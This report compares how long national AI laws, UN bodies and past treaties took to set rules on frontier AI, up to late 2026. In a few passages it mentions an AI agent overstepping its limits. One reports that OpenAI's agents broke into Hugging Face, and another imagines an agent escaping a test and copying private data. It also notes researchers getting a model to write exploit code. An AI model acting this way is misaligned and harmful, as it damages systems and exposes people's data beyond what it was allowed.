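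Utah's HB 286, which did concern frontier models, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Resistance failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the industry association had asked him to veto it.

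Signing a law doesn't guarantee that it will take effect either. Colorado's governor signed a law on high-risk uses of AI in May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start until June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then went to court over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law's duties had applied, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice.

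The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay entered into force eight months later, in July 2026, days before many of those duties would have applied. Duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

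The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission had proposed the amendment 13 months earlier. The EU can evidently amend a law much faster than it can write a new one, although a narrow ban on something almost everyone condemns is also easier to pass than rules for frontier models.

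### Congress and the state laws

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of the debate there is about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

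The Trump administration then tried to restrict state AI laws without a statute. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, an advocacy group, disputes the legal authority for both. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but the threat of lawsuits or lost funding could discourage other states from passing similar laws.

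A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Fiefia argued against a three-year pre-emption at a Washington panel that Keith reported on, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

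Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline of a federal law that would set a minimum for every state, overriding weaker state laws but letting stricter ones stand. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under Trahan's version, companies would still face different rules across states, and someone would have to decide which of two laws was stricter. New York's law, for example, has a shorter reporting deadline, but its other duties might be narrower.

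The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To enact a law, they still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and they are short of two-thirds in both. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

### The directive that took three days

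A government can act much faster by using powers it already has. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

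Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that outsiders could use to check this claim. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

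The directive led Anthropic to train a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after they had been in place for 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models.

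The government could move this quickly because it wrote to one company instead of making a general rule. It used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The most likely legal basis is a 2018 export control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department had often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. It did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place.

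It is not clear that the law allows this. Export control experts told the Miami Herald that customers generally use AI models remotely and export rules do not control remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have relied on the models' answers, since users receive those, but notes that the letter covered the models themselves. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling.

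Italy's data protection authority had already shown that a regulator can act quickly and still explain itself. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT and published its reasons, which included missing age checks. It then listed the changes the company had to make, and the service returned about four weeks after the order. The authority was applying the EU's general data protection law, in force since 2018, so companies already knew what powers it had and how to challenge them. Other developers could also read the order and fix the same problems, whereas after the American letter they had to guess what might lead to their receiving one.

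OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency could restrict their models if they ignored the June executive order on testing before release. The order is voluntary, so the threat of another letter may be pushing companies to comply much as a statute would, but without the limits a statute would set. Anthropic has asked for a statute. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process that applies equally to all developers.

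Presidents can also drop executive measures as quickly as they adopt them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. In September 2026 he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight board by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord imposes no legal duties, so they cannot be fined under it for missing those dates.

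### The fastest, the typical and the failed case

The fastest general rule, China's, took four months from proposal to legal force. The median for the five laws is 20 months, which is South Korea's time. Including the time spent on South Korea's lapsed bills and California's vetoed one raises the median only to 23 months, although South Korea's own time grows to more than five years. A typical national law is also slow compared with the models it covers. At the doubling times in the Scientific Panel's report, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow between 7-fold and 32-fold in 20 months.

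Britain is the clearest case of planned AI rules failing to become law. In July 2024 the government announced that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In September 2026, 26 months later, its update on AI policy listed no such bill. The government has a parliamentary majority that can pass laws quickly, considerable expertise and an institute that tests frontier models. The delay therefore comes more from political choice than from slow procedure, and its length alone does not distinguish between the two.

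Five laws are also too few to predict how long the next one will take, and they differ in what they require. The three that took between one and two years mostly require companies to plan for risks and report on them. They are weak evidence of how long a legislature would need to pass a stricter law, such as one requiring a regulator's approval before every release. That would cost developers more and give them more reason to fight the bill. With no known fines against frontier developers under these laws, the dates also don't show whether the quicker laws have made anyone safer.

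## What the United Nations has produced on AI and how long it took

Since October 2023, the United Nations has produced two expert reports on AI, a Global Digital Compact, three main General Assembly resolutions, a Scientific Panel and a two-day meeting in Geneva. None of these has created a legal duty for companies that build frontier models. Some of the steps took no longer than passing a national statute, so slow procedure only partly explains the lack of legal duties. UN members mostly chose to create bodies that assess and discuss AI, and gave none of them the task of regulating it.

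| Step | Date | Months since the step before | How states decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body forms | October 2023 | | Guterres convened it |
| First Assembly resolution on AI, led by the United States | March 2024 | 5 | Without a vote |
| Second resolution, led by China | July 2024 | 4 | Without a vote |
| Advisory body's final report and Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | 2 | Without a vote (Compact) |
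| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | 11 | Without a vote |
| Scientific Panel appointed | February 2026 | 6 | 117 votes to 2 |
| Panel's first report and first Global Dialogue | July 2026 | 5 | No decision needed |

### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States drafted the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to the Morning Star. The resolution supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it left each government to judge which systems those were. Asia Business Daily's *UN General Assembly Adopts First AI-Related Resolution* suggests that unanimous support could make the non-binding text a foundation for later rules.

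China's resolution followed just over three months later and asked richer countries to help developing ones gain access to AI. About 140 countries backed it, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the widening gap between developed and developing countries had prompted it. The United States and China thus supported each other's resolutions in 2024. They gave up little by doing so, since neither resolution required a government to change its laws or a developer to change a model.

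In September 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue. UN members promised both that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact left open who would choose the experts, what they could report on and what the dialogue could decide, and settling those questions took another 11 months.

### What negotiators removed

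Talks on the details, led by Spain and Costa Rica, began in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. An early draft, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 15 May, would have created a "Plenary on AI". The Plenary would have elected half of a 20-member committee to choose the Panel's experts, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

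The next draft dropped both the plenary and the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General would now issue an open call and send the Assembly a closed list of 40 names. This probably saved months, because members no longer had to elect a committee before choosing experts could begin. It also gave the Secretary-General more control over the selection, which the United States later criticised.

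Without the plenary, governments have no standing UN body for work on AI between the yearly meetings. CSIS describes the final resolution as a compromise at the "minimum common denominator". According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, told the Assembly that the group had been flexible in the talks but had not given up its priorities, including capacity-building.

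### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly adopted its four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025. Panel members serve for three years. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish thematic briefs, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. That disclosure rule is about the strictest requirement in the resolution, and it applies to experts who want to join the Panel, not to companies that release models.

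The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and other participants can discuss seven subjects, including safe AI, gaps in capacity and whether different countries' rules are compatible. If only governments spoke, two eight-hour days would give each of the 193 about five minutes. Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, then write a summary, which governments do not negotiate or adopt.

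The Assembly didn't ask the Dialogue to draft a treaty or give it the power to adopt one. The resolution doesn't expressly forbid rule-making, however, and governments could use what they hear at the Dialogue to prepare a treaty. The closest the resolution comes to rule-making is to ask the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

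The resolution schedules this review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which doesn't open until September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that it will coincide with the second Dialogue. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel members' terms run into 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

The resolution also provides no new budget, so the UN Secretariat has to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources. The Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend.

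### Civilian AI only

The Panel and the Dialogue cannot deal with military AI. Negotiators made this explicit in a June 2025 draft, and states discuss military uses elsewhere. For example, the General Assembly's disarmament committee produced a text on AI in the control of nuclear weapons (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

Excluding military AI made agreement easier, but frontier models have both civilian and military uses. A company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army, and a test of whether it can break into a power company's network matters to both civilian and military authorities. Guterres told the Dialogue that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, according to Donmez. If governments keep their most worrying evidence in military channels, the Panel will have to assess the risks without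 it.

### The Panel's appointment

The Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Guterres said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed.

US diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She also said the selection had not been transparent, and that Washington would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The committee that negotiators dropped might have answered the complaint about transparency, but it would hardly have satisfied a government that did not think the UN should have such a panel.

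### The first Global Dialogue

The Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July followed six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments, unlike most other groups, ranked capacity-building above safety in their submissions, and the outcome leans towards their priorities. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity. Another concerns the gaps in computing power, data and skills that determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

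CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the summary's recurring themes. None of these is a definition, test method or incident-reporting form that a legislature could copy into a bill on frontier models.

Attendance counts differ. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other accounts give up to 4,200 participants and about 170 countries. According to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in technology, co-chair Rein Tammsaar had mentioned only 2,200 participants and over 100 countries before the summary came out. On any of these counts, some UN members stayed away, but far more governments took part than in any AI summit of a few dozen states. The United States,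 which had skipped the launch event in September 2025, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland.

*Dialogue as Governance*, a 2026 EJIL: Talk! piece by three legal scholars, compares the speeches. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. Speakers often called for some coordination of rules but said little about where governments should deal with risks to peace and security. The piece identifies universal access to AI as the one theme that could produce commitments. This may be useful to many countries, but it would do little to restrain a frontier developer.

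Tammsaar saw the platform as the Dialogue's main achievement and hoped that coalitions of countries would take the work further. Participants in a Brookings discussion two weeks later were also fairly positive, and several called the result a glass half full. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the Geneva discussion too abstract. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning and asked for changes to make the second meeting more inclusive and effective.

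### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches by world leaders mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI.

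The Council had held an open debate on AI and international security a year earlier, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would put the technology within the Council's remit. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that such discussions could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

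A briefing obliges no one to act, but it lets Council members state their positions and hear useful facts from experts. In November, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that attackers now need a median of less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A body that waits for scheduled meetings could not respond to such threats case by case, and could at most require companies to prepare in advance.

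### The vote on Russia's draft

The broad agreement of 2024 and 2025 broke down in the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic questions and includes every UN member. Russia presented a 13-paragraph draft on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of civilian AI and called for wider access for developing countries. It also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, China and India in favour.

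The number of abstentions is less certain. Sputnik and other Russian outlets reported 42, while EconoTimes reported 47, citing a UN press release. The higher figure seems more likely because it would bring the total number of countries voting to 183, rather than 178, and EconoTimes reported totals of 183 and 184 for two other votes at the same meeting. However, EconoTimes also reported 47 abstentions on a trade resolution and may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

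Russia's mission to the UN dated the vote to 24 November, and EconoTimes dated it to the 25th. The earlier date must be right, because Sputnik published its story shortly before midnight on the 24th, New York time.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain objected that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that its draft duplicated nothing, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful part in writing the rules.

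A country could vote against this draft and still support international rules. Norway voted against it two months after helping to launch the call for control of frontier models. Mexico voted yes but asked other members to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, which resolution 79/325 had left to voluntary donors.

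The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December and will probably pass it, since the same countries sit in both bodies. But 79 votes are only about 41% of the membership, and the text deals with how the UN should discuss AI, not how developers should build it. If governments divide this sharply over process, they will find it harder to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

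### The UN's record on the clock

The UN took 11 months to agree on a text, counted from the Compact's promise to the adoption of resolution 79/325. The five laws in the earlier comparison took 3, 7, 8, 9 and 37 months to reach the same point. The UN was slower than China, South Korea, California and New York, but much faster than the EU.

California's SB 53 is a particularly close comparison. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, the month the UN talks opened, and the governor signed it a month after the Assembly adopted its resolution. Over almost the same nine months, California enacted reporting duties with penalties, while the UN set up a panel and a yearly meeting. California could learn from an earlier failed bill and the UN could draw on its advisory body's report, but the UN also needed the acceptance of governments that disagree about almost everything else.

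After that, the UN set up its institutions fairly quickly. The first Dialogue took place 10 months after the resolution, and the Panel finished its report in time for it. But no UN body yet has a mandate to negotiate a binding duty on frontier AI, so there is no start date from which to measure how long one would take.

The UN texts could also matter if national lawmakers or regulators relied on them, but they came too late to have much influence on the first AI laws. China's rules on generative AI took effect seven months before the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and the EU proposed its AI Act almost three years before the resolution. The American laws came later, but California's legislators could work from their own state's expert report, and New York then moved its law closer to California's.

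Chile's AI bill comes closer to an example of UN influence. The government introduced it in May 2024, borrowing the EU's approach of sorting uses by risk and drawing on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, though that is not a General Assembly text. A regulator could also cite a UN text to support its reading of a law, but it would still need a law that gave it power over the developer.

The UN's texts may have more influence on later laws. The common understandings that governments are supposed to reach around the second Dialogue could supply shared terms for countries that have not yet legislated, but only if they are far more specific than the summary from Geneva. These understandings will arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest, after New York's law has taken effect and nearly two years after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

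### The argument that facts must come first

Supporters of the UN's approach think it is wrong to judge these institutions by the rules they have produced. They argue that governments need a shared account of the evidence on what AI can do before they can agree on how to control it. On the UN's page about the Panel, Guterres said "rigorous, independent scientific insight" had been missing. He also argued that the Panel would let countries take part on an equal footing whatever their technical capacity. The IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, similarly calls the Panel's report an evidence base for policy.

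Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that different forums were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of the Panel's report and the earlier international safety report. Bengio had a role in both reports, which makes that agreement less impressive. The Panel can also work faster than its yearly schedule. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a brief on the attack, in time for the Assembly's main debates.

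The advisory body had the UN's climate panel partly in mind when it proposed the new AI panel. Governments created the climate panel in 1988 and adopted a framework convention on climate change four years later, in 1992. At that pace, they would agree on the text of an AI treaty in 2030 and would then still have to ratify it.

Disagreement over facts explains part of the US position. CSIS notes that Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", and better evidence might persuade a later administration that the danger is real. But the United States voted against the Panel before the Panel had published anything. Its main objection was to the UN having authority over AI, and more evidence would not answer that.

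Governments can also agree on a rule before they agree on every fact. They could require developers to report serious incidents, as California and the EU already do, while experts argue about how likely a catastrophe is. The UN could propose a common form for these reports before the Panel settles anything, although each government would have to require its own developers to fill it in.

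## What makes some treaties fast and others slow

Past treaties are the best guide to how long the UN would need to agree on a binding duty for frontier AI, and the time they took varies widely. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, governments wrote a treaty on reporting such accidents and brought it into force by that October. But the ban on nuclear test explosions that they agreed on in 1996 has still not entered into force.

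The table counts months from the formal mandate to negotiate. If there was no mandate, the count starts from the first event or public call that led to the rule.

| Agreement | Start | Agreed text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution 1373, on terrorism | September 2001 | September 2001 (under 1) | September 2001 (under 1) |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | May 1986 | September 1986 (4) | October 1986 (5) |
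| Security Council resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction | September 2003 | April 2004 (7) | April 2004 (7) |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 (11) | March 1999 (29) |
| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | May 2024 (23) | Not by October 2026 (52 so far) |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 (30) | January 1989 (46) |
| Nuclear test ban | August 1993 | September 1996 (37) | Not yet (about 400 so far) |
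| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2025, without a key annex (41) | Needs 60 ratifications |
| UN cybercrime convention | December 2019 | December 2024 (60) | Needs 40 ratifications |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014, talks only | None (150 so far) | None |

The accident convention took about as long as China's rules on generative AI. But the Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman gives as an example of swift action, took six months longer than the EU's AI Act to enter into force. It has a reputation for speed partly because people count from the start of formal negotiations in December 1986, only nine months before governments agreed on the text.

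### Talks that one country can block

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026, after a week in Geneva, governments extended the talks by two years, although Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

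The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva that "diplomats are very slow," but most states were ready to start. A month before the talks, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, had called for negotiations on binding rules in a committee of the General Assembly, well above the two-thirds that a treaty conference normally needs.

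The consensus rule does not fully explain the delay. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons under the same rule, less than two years after experts began preparing the text. No major army depended on those lasers. Chesterman observes that the more able governments are to deploy autonomous weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding limits on them. Governments have also argued for years about what counts as an autonomous weapon and as "meaningful human control".

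Countries frustrated by the need for consensus can negotiate elsewhere. When the same forum failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty. They finished it within a year, but China, Russia and the United States have never joined it.

Supporters of the nuclear test ban kept the big powers involved, but the treaty has still not entered into force. India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. To enter into force, the treaty must be ratified by all 44 states with nuclear reactors that it names. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The treaty may still have discouraged testing. From 1999 to 2024, only North Korea carried out a confirmed nuclear test explosion,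 though the main powers had already tested so much that they had less need to continue.

The UN cybercrime convention began with a vote much like the recent one on Russia's AI draft. In December 2019 the Assembly backed a Russian proposal for talks by 79 votes to 60, yet it later adopted the finished treaty without a vote. A divided start doesn't rule out an agreement, but this one took five years, even though negotiators could draw on the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty.

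The pandemic agreement was slow despite an enormous shock and an existing organisation to host the talks. Members of the World Health Organization started negotiating two years into the Covid-19 pandemic and needed 41 months to adopt a text. Even then, they left one of the hardest questions to an annex: what countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should receive from the companies that use them to make vaccines. The agreement could not open for signature until members had also adopted the annex.

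### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and two Security Council resolutions

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, once Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. In May 1986 the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, asked for a treaty on reporting accidents, and experts drafted it in about four weeks that summer. They could start from guidelines the agency had issued the year before. Only three states had to consent to the treaty, which they could do by signature alone, and it entered into force 30 days later.

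The treaty also required little of governments. A government must promptly tell the IAEA and the countries at risk about an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The treaty does not limit how anyone builds or runs a reactor, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The Montreal Protocol was much more demanding. It required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. In March 1985, governments had adopted a framework treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the CFCs. DuPont, which produced about a quarter, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol also restricted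 trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

The Security Council was faster still, because its binding decisions need no ratification. It adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordering every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Much of the content came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then. The Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, seven months after President George W. Bush called for it.

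Both resolutions still relied on parliaments to pass the laws they required, so the dates in the table show when governments became bound, not when banks or arms dealers did. Haste also left Resolution 1373 without a definition of terrorism, which allowed governments to use it against opponents who were not terrorists.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe negotiated the only binding international treaty devoted to AI in less than two years, counting from June 2022, when its Committee of Ministers gave the negotiating committee its mandate. Including preparatory work, which began in September 2019, the process took 56 months. Hoxtell reports that, because the AI Act was at a critical stage, European Commission officials deliberately slowed the early talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations started the following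 spring and ended in March 2024.

Negotiators saved time by keeping companies and civil society out of the drafting group. They circulated drafts for comment but left outsiders little time to respond. They also chose a loose treaty that many countries might join over a strict one with few members. Many EU governments preferred this, and the EU gave up little because the AI Act would still apply at home.

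The result is a treaty of principles. The convention requires parties to have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability in AI. People whose human rights an AI system violates must be able to seek a remedy and to get enough information to contest decisions the system made or strongly influenced. Governments must identify and reduce risks, consider whether some uses need a ban and, "where appropriate", require tests before a system's first use.

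Each party to the convention must appoint an independent overseer and report on its progress within two years of joining. A Conference of the Parties can interpret the treaty and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. The convention has no special rules for frontier models, sets no threshold for a dangerous capability, and does not specify which tests developers should run.

#### Private companies and research

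The hardest dispute concerned private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them unless a government opted out, while the United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators had no domestic law on private AI to build on and did not want to get ahead of Congress. The United States largely won, so each government can choose how to deal with companies that are not public contractors. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to them.

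Civil society groups objected that companies cause most of the risks. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, also regretted the unequal treatment and wanted member states that ratified the treaty to apply its principles fully to companies when they did so. Hoxtell found that companies' attendance at the main sessions fell considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023, because they could see that the treaty would not create direct obligations for them.

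The convention also exempts research on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and copies people's private data would probably meet that condition, but one that damages only a company's servers might not. Under the convention, governments should exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies. That comes close to a duty to share news of an escape, but the words "as appropriate" give each government wide discretion to withhold it.

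#### National security

The Americans argued that the treaty should cover national security, partly because countries that do not respect human rights would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. The EU could not agree, because its members had insisted on keeping security, intelligence and defence out of the AI Act.

Under the final text, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these should still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the security exemption applies to any type of organisation doing the work, so it can cover a private developer as well as an intelligence agency. The exemption matters for frontier AI because governments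 treat many of the worst risks, such as cyberattacks on power networks, as national security questions.

#### Who has joined

The United States did much to shape the treaty's scope and has signed it, but in late October 2026 the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified. The treaty also needs ratification by three Council of Europe members. Unless an EU country signs separately, which none has done, those three will have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Even if enough signatories had ratified in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027, almost five years after the mandate.

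Governments may be wary of ratifying. Portfolio suggests that one reason ratification has been slow is that the Conference of the Parties would then begin its work and could gradually turn vague principles into firmer expectations.

China cannot currently join the convention, even if it wants to. According to a note by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, countries outside the organisation that did not help draft the convention can join only after it enters into force and they are invited. Every existing party has to agree to the invitation, so one objection would keep China out. These rules suit a treaty among like-minded states better than the "globally applicable" framework the preamble calls for.

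The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* concludes from the treaty's exemptions that a UN effort might not produce a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's experience supports the slightly different conclusion that governments can agree on a binding text fairly quickly if they leave out what they disagree about most. At the UN, where China and Russia would also be negotiating, they might have to leave out even more.

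### Procedures that save time

The ozone treaties show how well a framework convention with later protocols can work. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before its framework convention entered into force. The same method took much longer for climate change. The 1992 framework convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which did not enter into force until 2005. The AI convention also allows for later instruments, but the conference that would consider them cannot meet before the convention enters into force.

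In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes another way to postpone difficult questions. States would set a fixed-term cap on the computing power used to train AI and create an organisation to work out when they could safely raise it. This could shorten the first negotiation, because governments would not have to agree in advance on what counts as safe. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the period preparing for a rapid expansion.

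Provisional application, which the nuclear accident convention allows, lets a government follow a treaty before ratifying it. The main agreement on world trade, the GATT, operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But a government can usually end provisional application at short notice, and it may lack the power to impose new duties on companies before its parliament has voted.

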